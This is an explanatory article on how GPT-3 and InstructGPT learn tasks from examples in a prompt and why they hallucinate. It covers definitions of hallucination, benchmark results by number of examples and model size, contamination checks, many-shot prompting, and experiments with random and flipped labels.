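# In-context learning and hallucination in GPT-3 and InstructGPT

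## What are GPT-3 and InstructGPT, and what do in-context learning and hallucination mean?

GPT-3 is a large language model, a neural network that produces text, which OpenAI introduced in 2020. InstructGPT is a family of models that OpenAI built by training GPT-3 further on answers and rankings from paid human raters, and announced in January 2022. GPT-3 became known for in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its input. Both GPT-3 and InstructGPT also hallucinate, which means they produce fluent but unsupported statements. In-context learning and hallucination both come from predicting the next piece of text.

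### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are units of text, often a word or part of a word. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. An autoregressive language model such as GPT-3 produces text by repeating this step, each time taking account of all the tokens before. The probability of a whole text of T tokens is therefore a product:

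P(x₁, …, x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Suppose a bridge opened in 1934, and a model is given the words "The bridge opened in". It might assign these made-up probabilities to the next token: 0.30 for "1931", 0.25 for "1932", 0.15 for "1934", 0.10 for "1929" and 0.20 for all other tokens combined. If a full stop follows any of the years with probability 0.9, the false ending "1931." has a probability of 0.30 × 0.9 = 0.27, and the true ending "1934." has 0.15 × 0.9 = 0.135. The false sentence is therefore twice as likely as the true one, and it reads just as well. The model correctly predicts that a year comes next, probably one around 1930, and lacks only the fact about this bridge.

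Those probabilities come from pretraining, in which an algorithm adjusts the network's weights, or parameters, over a very large body of text to reduce the cross-entropy loss. This loss is the average over all tokens of −ln P(the token that actually came next). If a training document reads "1934" and the model gave that token a probability of 0.15, the loss on that token is 1.90. At a probability of 0.9, it would be 0.11. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, describe the same procedure as maximum-likelihood estimation, which means fitting the model that makes the training text most probable. The loss has no separate term for truth, so where a document misstates the year, predicting the misstatement lowers the loss.

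To generate text, a program picks one token from the distribution, appends it and runs the model again. It can always take the most probable token, or it can sample, meaning it draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature causes much of the variation between answers. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) explains that low temperatures keep the output close to the high-probability tokens, while higher ones give more variety and more risk of error. Neither method is much use for the bridge, because always taking the top token gives 1931 every time and sampling gives one of the three wrong years in 65% of runs.

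*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) reports a case in which a model was asked for the molecular target of the cancer drug sotorasib. Given identical instructions, the model sometimes named the correct protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D.

### From GPT-3 to InstructGPT

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier non-sparse language model (Brown, Mann et al., 2020, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*). OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, about 60% of them from a filtered crawl of the public web and the rest from other web pages, two collections of books and English Wikipedia. GPT-3's context window, the most text it can take into account at once, is 2,048 tokens, or very roughly 1,500 English words. Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions,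 the smallest with 125 million parameters, to see what changes with size.

GPT-3 is a transformer, a network that turns each token into a long list of numbers and revises these lists in a series of layers. In each layer, components called attention heads move information from earlier token positions to the current one, and each head computes how much weight to give each earlier position. The full GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads in each.

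GPT-3 is what researchers call a base model, meaning that it was pretrained and then not trained further. It continues whatever text it is given, even when that text is a request. *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), the OpenAI post that announced InstructGPT, attributes part of GPT-3's bad output to this gap between predicting internet text and doing what a user wants. In OpenAI's example, GPT-3 was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. It responded with more requests, for explanations of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. This is a sensible continuation, since the original request could easily appear in a list of exercises. InstructGPT, given the same request, began to explain that people went to the moon.

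In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) built InstructGPT in three sizes (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters) on the GPT-3 architecture. InstructGPT differs from GPT-3 only in its further training on human data. Training a base model further so that it carries out requests is called instruction tuning. OpenAI reported in a post that InstructGPT's further training used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining, and could teach the model little that was new. It added that the training can be thought of as unlocking abilities GPT-3 already had. InstructGPT still writes by predicting one token after another, but with different probabilities.

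OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT as a "sibling model" to InstructGPT and built it from the later GPT-3.5 series using nearly the same methods. Current large language models are still pretrained to predict the next token and then trained further.

### Learning from the prompt

Before GPT-3, developers usually adapted a language model to a particular task by fine-tuning it. They collected labelled examples, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands, and trained the model further on them, which changed its weights. In-context learning does not change the weights. The user puts an instruction, some worked examples or both into the input (the prompt), and the model continues from there. Each worked example, an input together with its answer, is called a demonstration.

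Brown and colleagues sort prompts by the number of demonstrations. For translation from English into French, the three kinds might look like this:

```
ZERO-SHOT
Translate English to French.
window =>

ONE-SHOT
Translate English to French.
bread => pain
window =>

FEW-SHOT
Translate English to French.
bread => pain
river => rivière
horse => cheval
window =>
```

In all three, a good continuation is "fenêtre". The model computes P_θ(answer | instruction, demonstrations, new input), where θ is the model's weights, unchanged since pretraining. Fine-tuning on the same word pairs would instead change θ to some new θ′, and the model could then translate without examples in the prompt. What a model learns in context is lost once the examples are removed from the prompt.

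The few-shot prompts in the GPT-3 experiments usually contained between 10 and 100 demonstrations, because that is how many fit into 2,048 tokens. For some tasks, the prompts included no instruction. In older papers, some researchers used "zero-shot transfer" for any use of a model without weight updates, even with several demonstrations in the prompt. Since Brown and colleagues' GPT-3 paper, "zero-shot" has meant that the prompt contains no demonstrations.

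Demonstrations can clarify what an instruction leaves open. Brown and colleagues consider the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some cases, such as a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash, where even a person might not know which columns to include. A base model also faces the problem seen with the moon-landing prompt, which was zero-shot too. An instruction alone does not establish that an answer comes next. After three lines of the form "horse => cheval", the model is more likely to continue with a French word than with another instruction.

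The word "learning" may overstate what happens in in-context learning. Brown and colleagues chose their terms to leave open whether the model learns a new task from the prompt or recognises one from pretraining. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) defines in-context learning by its procedure, generating output conditional on an input sequence without updating parameters, which fits either reading.

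### What counts as a hallucination

The word "hallucination" originally had a favourable sense. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces it to computer vision work on superresolution, where a program usefully fills in detail that a blurred image lacks. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the unfavourable sense for text to machine translation studies of output that had lost all connection with the source sentence. That sense then spread to summaries and later to factual errors of any kind.

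That history has left two yardsticks in use. The definition that Ji and colleagues call standard covers text that is "nonsensical or unfaithful to the provided source content", so it measures output against whatever text the user supplied. They name agreement with that text faithfulness, and agreement with the world factuality. Within unfaithful output they separate two kinds:

- An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source. An article says that the US regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and the summary says 2021.
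- An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts. An article on COVID-19 vaccines does not mention China, and the summary says that China has already started clinical trials.

An extrinsic hallucination can be true. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) describe a summary that correctly dated a London mayoral election to 2016, although the article being summarized did not give the year. They call such cases factual hallucinations and are willing to accept them when they improve the summary.

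Maynez and colleagues had trained annotators check model-written, one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles. More than 70% of the summaries contained a hallucination, and over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations, which add information the article doesn't support, were wrong. They also found that pretrained models had the highest share of true additions. Since the summarisers were small and predated GPT-3, the 90% figure may not apply to models trained on far more text.

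Researchers also define intrinsic and extrinsic hallucination differently. Maynez and colleagues classify hallucinations by origin, as intrinsic if they distort material from the document and extrinsic if they ignore the document. One of their intrinsic examples calls Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", which the article did not confirm. If the article did not contradict it either, the phrase would be extrinsic under the definitions of Ji and colleagues. More recent work often uses a different top-level division, into factuality and faithfulness hallucinations. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) counts departures from the user's instruction, departures from the supplied context and logical errors as faithfulness hallucinations.

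The task determines whether an answer should be checked for hallucination against the input or against facts about the world. In a closed-domain task, such as summarising a document or answering a question about it, the answer should contain only information from the input. Ouyang and colleagues use "hallucination" in this sense, and their rates for InstructGPT refer to such tasks. A closed-book question supplies no source text, so the model has to answer from its weights, and the answer can only be checked against facts about the world. Closed-domain and closed-book tasks are nearly opposite despite their similar names, and a model could improve on one and not the other.

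The bridge can show how much the standards differ. Suppose a user asks for a summary of a newspaper article that wrongly says the bridge opened in 1936. The bridge is made of steel, but the article doesn't mention this.

| Statement in the summary | Against the article | Against the world |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge opened in 1936. | agrees | false |
| The bridge opened in 1934. | conflicts | true |
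| It is a steel bridge. | absent from it | true |
| It is a stone bridge. | absent from it | false |

The last three statements are hallucinations by the definition of Maynez and colleagues. Kalai and colleagues use the word for confident, plausible falsehoods, which, read literally, covers the first statement and the last. Only the last, about the stone bridge, meets both definitions. It is a clear case of hallucination, a fluent statement presented as fact that neither the input nor the facts support.

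Liu and colleagues give a similar example. A passage says that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, a user asks where he lives, and the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Researchers working on summarisation might call that a hallucination, while those working on general question answering might not. Liu and colleagues propose specifying, for every test, what counts as true and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. A response then contains a hallucination if at least one of its claims is false by that standard. Claims that the standard cannot settle count as "unknown", so some of what other researchers classify as extrinsic hallucination would no longer be included. A reported fall in hallucinations is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how they were counted.

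Some researchers prefer the term "confabulation" to "hallucination". Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that a hallucination in psychiatry is a sensory experience without an outside stimulus, and language models have no sensory experiences. Confabulation is the psychiatric term for producing a false memory with no intent to deceive, though they grant that fewer people know it. De Boer and colleagues agree, but they do not count errors a model picked up from its training data. The US standards agency NIST also lists the risk as confabulation, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024).

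"Confabulation" also has a second, narrower use. Farquhar and colleagues use it for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed used in sampling. This covers the sotorasib answers but not a popular misconception that a model repeats every time, and Farquhar and colleagues think it is unhelpful to group the two together. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (Li and Du, 2026) also treats confabulation as one form of hallucination, in which a model answers without enough knowledge and may contradict itself from one run to the next. The bridge's opening year would be a confabulation in this sense if repeated runs gave 1931, then 1929, then 1932, but not if the model always gave the same wrong year because many web pages had copied it.

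## What did GPT-3 show that examples in a prompt can do?

GPT-2, OpenAI's model before GPT-3, could already do some in-context learning. It could attempt a task from a description in its input, but it did poorly, getting 4% right on Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge. Brown and colleagues suspected that the model was too small. Earlier researchers had found that the loss on next-token prediction falls smoothly as models grow, and the ability to use examples might also improve with size.

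"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" tested GPT-3 and seven smaller versions, all trained on the same amount of text, on more than two dozen existing datasets and several tasks created for the paper. It used zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot prompts.

### How the tests worked

For each test question, Brown and colleagues drew demonstrations at random from the task's training set and put them before the question. More demonstrations usually helped, but not always, so where they could, they tried a few numbers of demonstrations on separate practice questions and used the best one for the real test. The few-shot scores therefore include a little tuning. On multiple-choice tests, they compared the probabilities the model assigned to the options, usually per token so that long options had no disadvantage. On open questions, the model wrote out an answer.

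Brown and colleagues describe GPT-3's training and use as meta-learning, or learning to learn, with one loop inside another. The outer loop is pretraining, which changes the model's weights. The inner loop happens while the model reads a single input, and it changes only the model's internal activations. Some training documents repeat the same small task many times, such as a bilingual word list or a page of solved sums, and their later lines are easier to predict using the earlier ones. Because pretraining lowers the loss on every token, it favours weights that let the model pick up such a pattern partway through a document. A few-shot prompt resembles one of these documents with the last answer missing. This account of where the ability comes from is plausible, but Brown and colleagues did not test it, as they could have by training a model on text without such repetition.

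### Scores with and without examples

The scores below are GPT-3's percentages of correct answers. The number in brackets is how many demonstrations the few-shot prompts contained.

| Test | No example | One example | Several examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 (64) |
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 (64) |
| WebQuestions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 (64) |
| Three-digit addition | 34.2 | 65.5 | 80.4 (50) |
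| Removing inserted symbols from words | 8.26 | 45.4 | 67.2 (100) |

TriviaQA, Natural Questions and WebQuestions are closed-book tests, with questions such as which school Burne Hogarth established. The demonstrations are other questions with their answers, so even 64 of them would rarely contain the fact needed to answer the new question. When demonstrations raise the score anyway, the knowledge was mostly in the model's weights already, and the examples helped the model produce it in a form that is scored as correct.

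This matters most for WebQuestions, where the score nearly tripled. Brown and colleagues suggest that the questions, or the style of their answers, were unlike most of GPT-3's training data. If so, the zero-shot score of 14.4% greatly understates how much the model had learned. Even with 64 examples, though, GPT-3 missed 70% of Natural Questions.

The strongest closed-book system that Brown and colleagues listed for comparison was an 11-billion-parameter version of T5. Other researchers had given it extra pretraining for question answering and then fine-tuned it on each dataset. It scored 60.5% on TriviaQA, 36.6% on Natural Questions and 44.7% on WebQuestions. Without fine-tuning, GPT-3 beat it on TriviaQA and came fairly close on WebQuestions. But GPT-3 is 16 times as large, so the comparison does not show that prompting is as good as fine-tuning for a given model. Brown and colleagues left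 fine-tuning GPT-3 to future work.

### Why the invented tasks matter most

A quiz score mixes what the model knows with what it picks up from the prompt. Brown and colleagues therefore made up tasks that the training data was unlikely to contain in the same form. For arithmetic, they generated 2,000 random problems for each of ten kinds of calculation. For word puzzles, they took 10,000 common English words and distorted them in five ways. One puzzle inserts a random space or punctuation mark between the letters:

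```
r e!c.i p r o.c a/l = reciprocal
```

When asked to remove random punctuation and spaces inserted into a word, GPT-3 scored 8.26% with no examples, 45.4% with one, and 67.2% with a hundred. On words with cycled letters, such as "lyinevitab" for "inevitably", the corresponding scores were 3.66%, 21.7% and 37.9%. On anagrams that keep the first and last letters in place, GPT-3 rose from 2.28% with no examples to 15.1% with a hundred. These puzzles are hard for a model that reads tokens, because a token covers about 0.7 words on average and the model has to work out the letters inside it.

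Brown and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 "really does appear to learn these tasks at test time", although they could not confirm that the training data contained nothing similar. Their prompts complicate this conclusion because all five puzzles have the same instruction, to unscramble the letters into a word. This is misleading for the puzzle that adds punctuation between a word's letters, since the letters are already in the right order. Part of the jump after one example may come from the example showing what the puzzle is. The further rise to 67.2% is harder to explain this way, because one example already makes the puzzle fairly clear.

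Arithmetic is weaker evidence of new learning, because GPT-3 could do some of it without examples. It solved 76.9% of two-digit additions from the question alone and all of them with 50 demonstrations. Even with demonstrations, its accuracy fell to 80.4% for three-digit numbers, 25.5% for four and 9.3% for five. A reliable procedure for carrying would work on numbers of any length, so GPT-3 evidently did not have one, even after seeing 50 solved sums.

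In a smaller test, Brown and colleagues defined nonexistent words and had GPT-3 use them in sentences. One definition was that to "screeg" something is to swing a sword at it. GPT-3 wrote a sentence about people who "screeghed at each other" and then went out for ice cream. The past tense is plausible, though the usage is slightly off. Brown and colleagues found all five of GPT-3's sentences correct or at least plausible, but five sentences judged by eye are weak evidence of how reliably GPT-3 can do this.

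### Larger models gained more from examples

Comparing the eight model sizes shows how the benefit of examples changes with scale. The table includes four of them, with zero-shot scores before the arrow and few-shot scores after it. The SuperGLUE score is an average over eight tests of language understanding.

| Parameters | Removing symbols | SuperGLUE | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.00 → 0.11 | 40.6 → 50.2 | 4.15 → 6.96 |
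| 1.3 billion | 0.00 → 4.18 | 49.6 → 60.0 | 19.7 → 32.1 |
| 13 billion | 0.89 → 27.3 | 54.4 → 66.9 | 41.8 → 57.5 |
| 175 billion | 8.26 → 67.2 | 58.2 → 73.2 | 64.3 → 71.2 |

On the symbol puzzle, a hundred examples raised the largest model's score by 59 percentage points but barely helped the smallest. On SuperGLUE, the gain from examples grew from about 10 points for the smallest model to 15 for the largest. GPT-3 needed fewer than eight examples per SuperGLUE task to outscore BERT-Large, an earlier and much smaller model fine-tuned on 125,000 examples. The best fine-tuned system still scored much higher on the official test, at 89.0 to GPT-3's 71.8.

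TriviaQA is an exception. The gain from examples rose to 15.7 points at 13 billion parameters, then fell to 6.9 for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. GPT-3 had less room to improve, but that does not fully explain the drop, because examples also removed a smaller share of its errors (19%, compared with 27% for the 13-billion-parameter model). One possible reason is that GPT-3 already answered trivia questions well without examples, so it needed them less to show what kind of answer to give.

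Examples can also lower accuracy. LAMBADA tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage. Without a sign that the passage ends there, a language model also assigns probability to words that would continue the sentence. For the one-shot and few-shot prompts, Brown and colleagues turned the passages into fill-in-the-blank exercises. GPT-3's accuracy rose from 76.2% with no examples to 86.4% with 15, but dropped to 72.5% with one. The smallest model fell from 42.7% to 22.0% and stayed there with more examples. Brown and colleagues think all the models needed several examples to recognise the pattern. Even 15 were apparently too few for the smallest model.

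On most tests, the gap between scores with and without examples in the prompt widened as models got larger. Brown and colleagues read this as a sign that larger models may be better at learning from a prompt. The scores also fit another explanation, that larger models picked up more tasks in pretraining, so the examples can draw on more existing skills.

### Where examples did not help

Every model in the series almost always failed to reverse a word. With a hundred examples in the prompt, GPT-3 solved puzzles such as turning "stcejbo" into "objects" 0.44% of the time. Reversing a word follows a simpler rule than solving an anagram, which may require trying several arrangements, so a puzzle's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for GPT-3.

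GPT-3 did no better than guessing on WiC, a test that asks whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. For example, an outfitter who equips a safari and an outfitter who sells boots count as different senses. GPT-3 scored 49.4% few-shot, and Brown and colleagues tried several other phrasings without success. On the practice questions, all eight models scored 0.00% without an example, probably because they never answered in the required form. A single example raised GPT-3's score to 48.6% by showing the model how to answer, though it didn't help the model tell which answer was right.

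Natural language inference also requires the model to compare two pieces of text and decide whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. On ANLI, a set of these problems chosen to be hard for language models, the smaller models scored about 33%, which is chance. GPT-3 scored 36.8%, 34.0% and 40.2% on the three parts. It did better on RTE, an easier test with only two possible answers, scoring 69.0% against 71.7% for fine-tuned BERT-Large. Brown and colleagues suspect that GPT-3's design is part of the reason, because it reads only from left to right and a model that reads in both directions may be better at comparing passages, but they did not train such a model to check.

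Examples made no clear difference on Winograd sentences, which test whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to when only the meaning settles it. GPT-3 scored 88.3% with no example, 89.7% with one and 88.6% with seven, differences of only a few sentences in a set of 273. Examples did help on Winogrande, a harder test of the same kind, where the score rose from 70.2% to 77.7%. Perhaps the Winograd sentences left too little room for improvement. GPT-3 had also seen many of them in training.

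### Test questions in the training data

When a model is trained on a large part of the web, its training data may include the test questions and their answers. Brown and colleagues tried to prevent this by searching the training data for runs of 13 words that also occurred in a test, and cutting out the surrounding passage. A bug left some overlaps in place, and by the time they noticed it, training GPT-3 again would have cost too much.

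They then measured the damage. For each test they set aside every item that shared a run of words with any training document, usually 8 to 13 words depending on the test, and scored GPT-3 again on the rest. If it had memorised answers, its score on the clean items should be lower. On the three closed-book tests it barely moved:

| Test | All items | Clean items only |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 71.2 | 71.3 |
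| Natural Questions | 29.9 | 29.8 |
| WebQuestions | 41.5 | 41.5 |
| Winograd | 88.6 | 86.2 |
| PIQA | 82.3 | 79.3 |

Scores on Winograd and PIQA, a test of practical common sense, did drop. Brown and colleagues found 132 of the Winograd sentences in the training data, though in a different format, and marked both results with an asterisk. They suspected that PIQA's overlapping items were simply easier, because a model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorise, showed a similar drop. They withheld results for several language-modelling tests because the training data contained nearly all of the text.

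High overlap with the training data was often harmless. In three reading-comprehension tests, more than 90% of the items matched something in the training data, but in the cases Brown and colleagues checked, it contained only the passage, not the question and answer. But a search for exact runs of words misses a question that a web page phrases differently, and the clean items might happen to be easier than the rest, which would hide an effect of memorisation. Brown and colleagues consider this second problem unlikely because so many tests showed almost no change.

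The researchers searched the training data for the three-digit addition problems in the test, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17 of the 2,000. An equivalent search for subtraction problems found 2 of 2,000. Even if GPT-3 had memorised all 17 addition problems, they would account for less than one percentage point of its 80.4% accuracy on three-digit addition. The search would have missed problems in another layout, such as a column of figures. But GPT-3's wrong answers also suggest that it was calculating in some way, since it often failed to carry a 1, a mistake that reciting a memorised table would not produce.

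### The question Brown and colleagues left open

Even if GPT-3 never saw a particular sum in pretraining, it may have learned addition there. Brown and colleagues say they cannot tell whether few-shot prompting teaches the model a new task or helps it recognise one it already learned in pretraining. At one end of the range they describe, the training data contains the same task in the same form. Further along, the model knows the task in another format, or adapts a general skill, such as answering questions, to a particular style. At the far end, it learns something entirely new from the prompt.

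Tasks probably vary in how much they rely on pretraining and how much on new learning from the examples. Translating French into English must rely on pretraining, since 64 pairs of sentences are too few to learn French from. Yet those 64 pairs raised GPT-3's score from 21.2 to 39.2 on BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations. Brown and colleagues consider the word puzzles and nonsense words the best candidates for new learning. Later researchers tested this more directly, for example by putting wrong labels on the examples.

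### Hundreds of examples

By 2025, context windows could hold far more examples than GPT-3's. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 had windows of up to 128,000 tokens, over sixty times the size of GPT-3's, according to *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching* (2025). Researchers call prompting with hundreds or thousands of examples many-shot learning.

Putting many examples in a prompt works best for sorting text into categories. According to the overview in *AdapShot* (2026), scores keep rising as examples are added, particularly when there are many categories, and the order of the examples matters less. This makes sense for a dataset like BANKING77, which has 77 categories of questions from bank customers, because a prompt with 50 examples cannot include one from each category. *Learning how to Forget* (2026) makes such tests stricter by replacing the category names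 with numbers, so a model has to work out what each number stands for from the examples and cannot guess from the name.

The pattern is similar outside text. *Video models are in-context learners* (2026) reports that errors on a visual puzzle fell reliably as the video model Omni 1.1 received more examples.

However, adding more examples brings diminishing gains. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), language models read random walks through an invented network and had to name the point two steps to the right of a given point. The demonstrations used the same layout with different names at each point, so copying an answer didn't help. Every model improved over its zero-shot score, but the benefit levelled off as the number of examples rose to 32.

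Adding examples has a less predictable effect on problems that take several steps of reasoning. In *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave eight models up to 128 examples, each with its reasoning written out. Four were ordinary instruction-tuned models and four were reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. With more examples, the ordinary models improved steadily on classification, but their results on mathematics were erratic and often got worse, even for a model with 70 billion parameters. The reasoning models mostly kept improving. Qwen3-14B, for instance, went from 66.18% on geometry with 16 examples to 73.07% with 128, and wrote 24% less reasoning per problem.

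Chung and colleagues argue that the reasoning models extract a method from the examples, while ordinary models match surface patterns. To support this, they switched off Qwen3-14B's reasoning but kept the 128 examples, and its geometry score fell to 65.76%. This supports their claim less than it seems to, because reasoning might help just as much with a short prompt. Another of their experiments is more convincing. Choosing examples whose questions resembled the new one improved results on BANKING77 but worsened them on mathematics, where similar-sounding problems can need different methods. The order of the examples also mattered more as their number grew, the opposite of what happens in classification.

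*Revisiting LLMs as Context Engineers* (2026) reports a much steeper fall. In settings where prompts with examples already did worse than step-by-step reasoning without any, replacing random examples with ones retrieved from the training set cut accuracy from 68.10% to 26.50%. The paper attributes the fall to long prompts impairing reasoning and examples distracting the model from the problem. The effect of length depends on the task. *AdapShot* cites work by Zou and colleagues (2025) in which models could handle 64,000 tokens of examples when they only had to find similar ones, but some got worse at 16,000 when they had to learn from all of them.

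With enough examples, the wording around them should matter less. *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (2026) proves that, under its assumptions, the upper limit on the prompt template's influence generally shrinks exponentially with the number of examples.

Long prompts also allow a fairer comparison with fine-tuning than the one between GPT-3 and T5, because the same model can learn from the same examples either way. *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison using invented languages. A set of grammar rules generates strings of symbols, and the model is given between 1 and 1,024 of them with no instructions. It passes the test if it assigns a higher probability to valid new strings than to strings with small errors. Across 18 models with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, fine-tuning generally worked better, although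 a few models came close through the prompt alone. When the test strings came from a different language, the two methods did equally well, and both succeeded only if that language was close to the one in the examples.

Larger models did better in context, as in the GPT-3 experiments, but they did not do better with fine-tuning. Ghosh and colleagues also changed the tokens that made up the strings. Fine-tuning worked about as well with any of them, while in-context learning worked better with some than with others. Each prompt contained all the evidence about the grammar, so some of this difference must come from what the models had learned about the tokens in pretraining.

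## Does the model learn the task from the examples or recognise one it already knows?

Suppose a prompt contains sixteen film reviews, each labelled "positive" or "negative", followed by a new review. A model might label the new review correctly because it has learned from the sixteen examples which reviews get which label. Or it might have already learned to do this from the many rated reviews in its pretraining data, so that it needs the examples only to identify the task. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) call the first ability "task learning" and the second "task recognition" in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*.

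With correct labels, both abilities lead to the same answer, so researchers change the labels to tell them apart. The table shows how accurate a model with only one of these abilities would be on a two-label task. Researchers randomise or flip labels only in the examples, and still score the model's answer against the true label. With invented labels, the right answer is whichever word the examples pair with that kind of review.

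| Labels in the examples | Recognition only | Learning only |
|---|---|---|
| Random | hardly changes | about 50% |
| Flipped, so that good reviews are "negative" | hardly changes | close to 0% |
| Invented, such as "foo" and "bar" | about 50% | hardly changes |

### Recognition as Bayesian inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, give recognition a mathematical form. They assume that every pretraining document follows a hidden concept, such as the layout of a short biography, which goes from name to nationality to occupation. To predict the later sentences well, a model has to infer the concept from the earlier ones, and it can do the same with a prompt. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3's most probable continuation of "Marie Curie was" is "Polish". The prediction is an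 average over tasks, weighted by how probable each task is given the prompt:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt), summed over all tasks

Bayes' rule supplies the weights. As an example with made-up numbers, let task A be giving a person's occupation and task B giving their nationality. Suppose A is nine times as common in pretraining after a name and "was", so the prior odds are 9 to 1 against B. Suppose also that each demonstration, such as "Albert Einstein was German", is four times as likely under B as under A. After n demonstrations, the odds of B are 4ⁿ to 9. If "Polish" has a probability of 0.8 under B and 0 under A, its overall probability rises with B's:

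| Demonstrations | Odds of B | Probability of B | Probability of "Polish" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 9 | 10% | 8% |
| 1 | 4 to 9 | 31% | 25% |
| 2 | 16 to 9 | 64% | 51% |
| 3 | 64 to 9 | 88% | 70% |

The demonstrations teach the model nothing about Marie Curie. They only shift weight towards a task it could already do.

Real prompts are harder to analyse because they join examples in ways that ordinary documents don't. A biography, for example, wouldn't go straight from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that the predictions still approach the best possible accuracy as the number of examples grows, provided each example carries more information about the task than the unnatural joins take away. Longer examples carry more information. Some of it is in the inputs, so a list of film reviews suggests a task about opinions even if every label is wrong.

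They also trained small transformers on about 10 million tokens of artificial text, generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, but stayed flat when the training text contained only one concept. The models also failed on prompts built from concepts absent from training. These results would be expected if the models only recognised tasks they already knew, although five concepts are far fewer than a web crawl contains.

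Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, prove a related result for a limited number of examples. If pretraining text is a mixture of hidden tasks, a model can efficiently identify one of them from a prompt, and they conclude that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it. This conclusion depends heavily on their assumption, because if the text already contains the tasks, the model has little left to learn from a prompt. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, also link a model's in-context performance on any task to the whole set of tasks it encountered in pretraining.

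### Random labels often cost little

The best-known experimental support for recognition comes from Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They gave six language models, from 774 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, prompts with 16 examples and replaced each label with one drawn at random from the task's own labels. Scores fell by only 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions. Min and colleagues ran GPT-3 on only six of the 26 datasets.

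Models usually did better with examples whose labels were all wrong than with no examples. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, lost nearly 10 points on classification because of the wrong labels but still did significantly better than without examples.

Other changes to the examples did more damage. Replacing the inputs with random sentences from another source lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model predicted the label from the input, but by at most 2 when Min and colleagues used the reverse method, which scores how well each label predicts the input. Examples with only inputs or only labels helped little or not at all. The models evidently gained a lot from seeing what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and how inputs and answers were laid out together.

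Min and colleagues conclude that the models do not learn new tasks from the prompt, if learning a task means picking up which inputs go with which labels. They accept that the models learn in a looser sense, by adapting to the format and the range of answers. They also warn that results vary between datasets in ways their averages don't show. On one set of financial news sentences, random labels lowered GPT-J's score by nearly 14 points.

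### Where the labels did matter

*Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, a 2022 reply, puts more weight on those differences. It reports that on a hate-speech dataset, GPT-J's accuracy was up to 80 points lower with entirely wrong labels than with correct ones. A drop of that size leaves accuracy at 20% or less, so the wrong labels must have influenced the answers. Across 17 datasets, accuracy fell by about 0.31 points for every percentage point of labels made wrong, or about 31 points between all correct and all wrong. The datasets where labels made little difference were mostly ones where the model could hardly do the task, so including them in an average makes labels look less important than they are.

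Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, add that accuracy misses some changes in a model's predictions. If random labels lower the probability of the right answer from 0.95 to 0.6, that answer is still the top choice and accuracy does not change. They therefore measured the log probability that models gave the correct label, on nine tasks and with as many examples as the context window could hold. When a model given correct labels did better than guessing, random labels almost always made its predictions significantly worse.

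The largest model Kossen and colleagues tested, LLaMA-2 with 70 billion parameters, got worse on all nine tasks. On SST-2, a set of film reviews, the average log probability it gave the correct label fell by 0.51, which corresponds to a drop of about 40% in probability. They also found that the drop was larger with more examples, and Min and colleagues had mostly used no more than 16.

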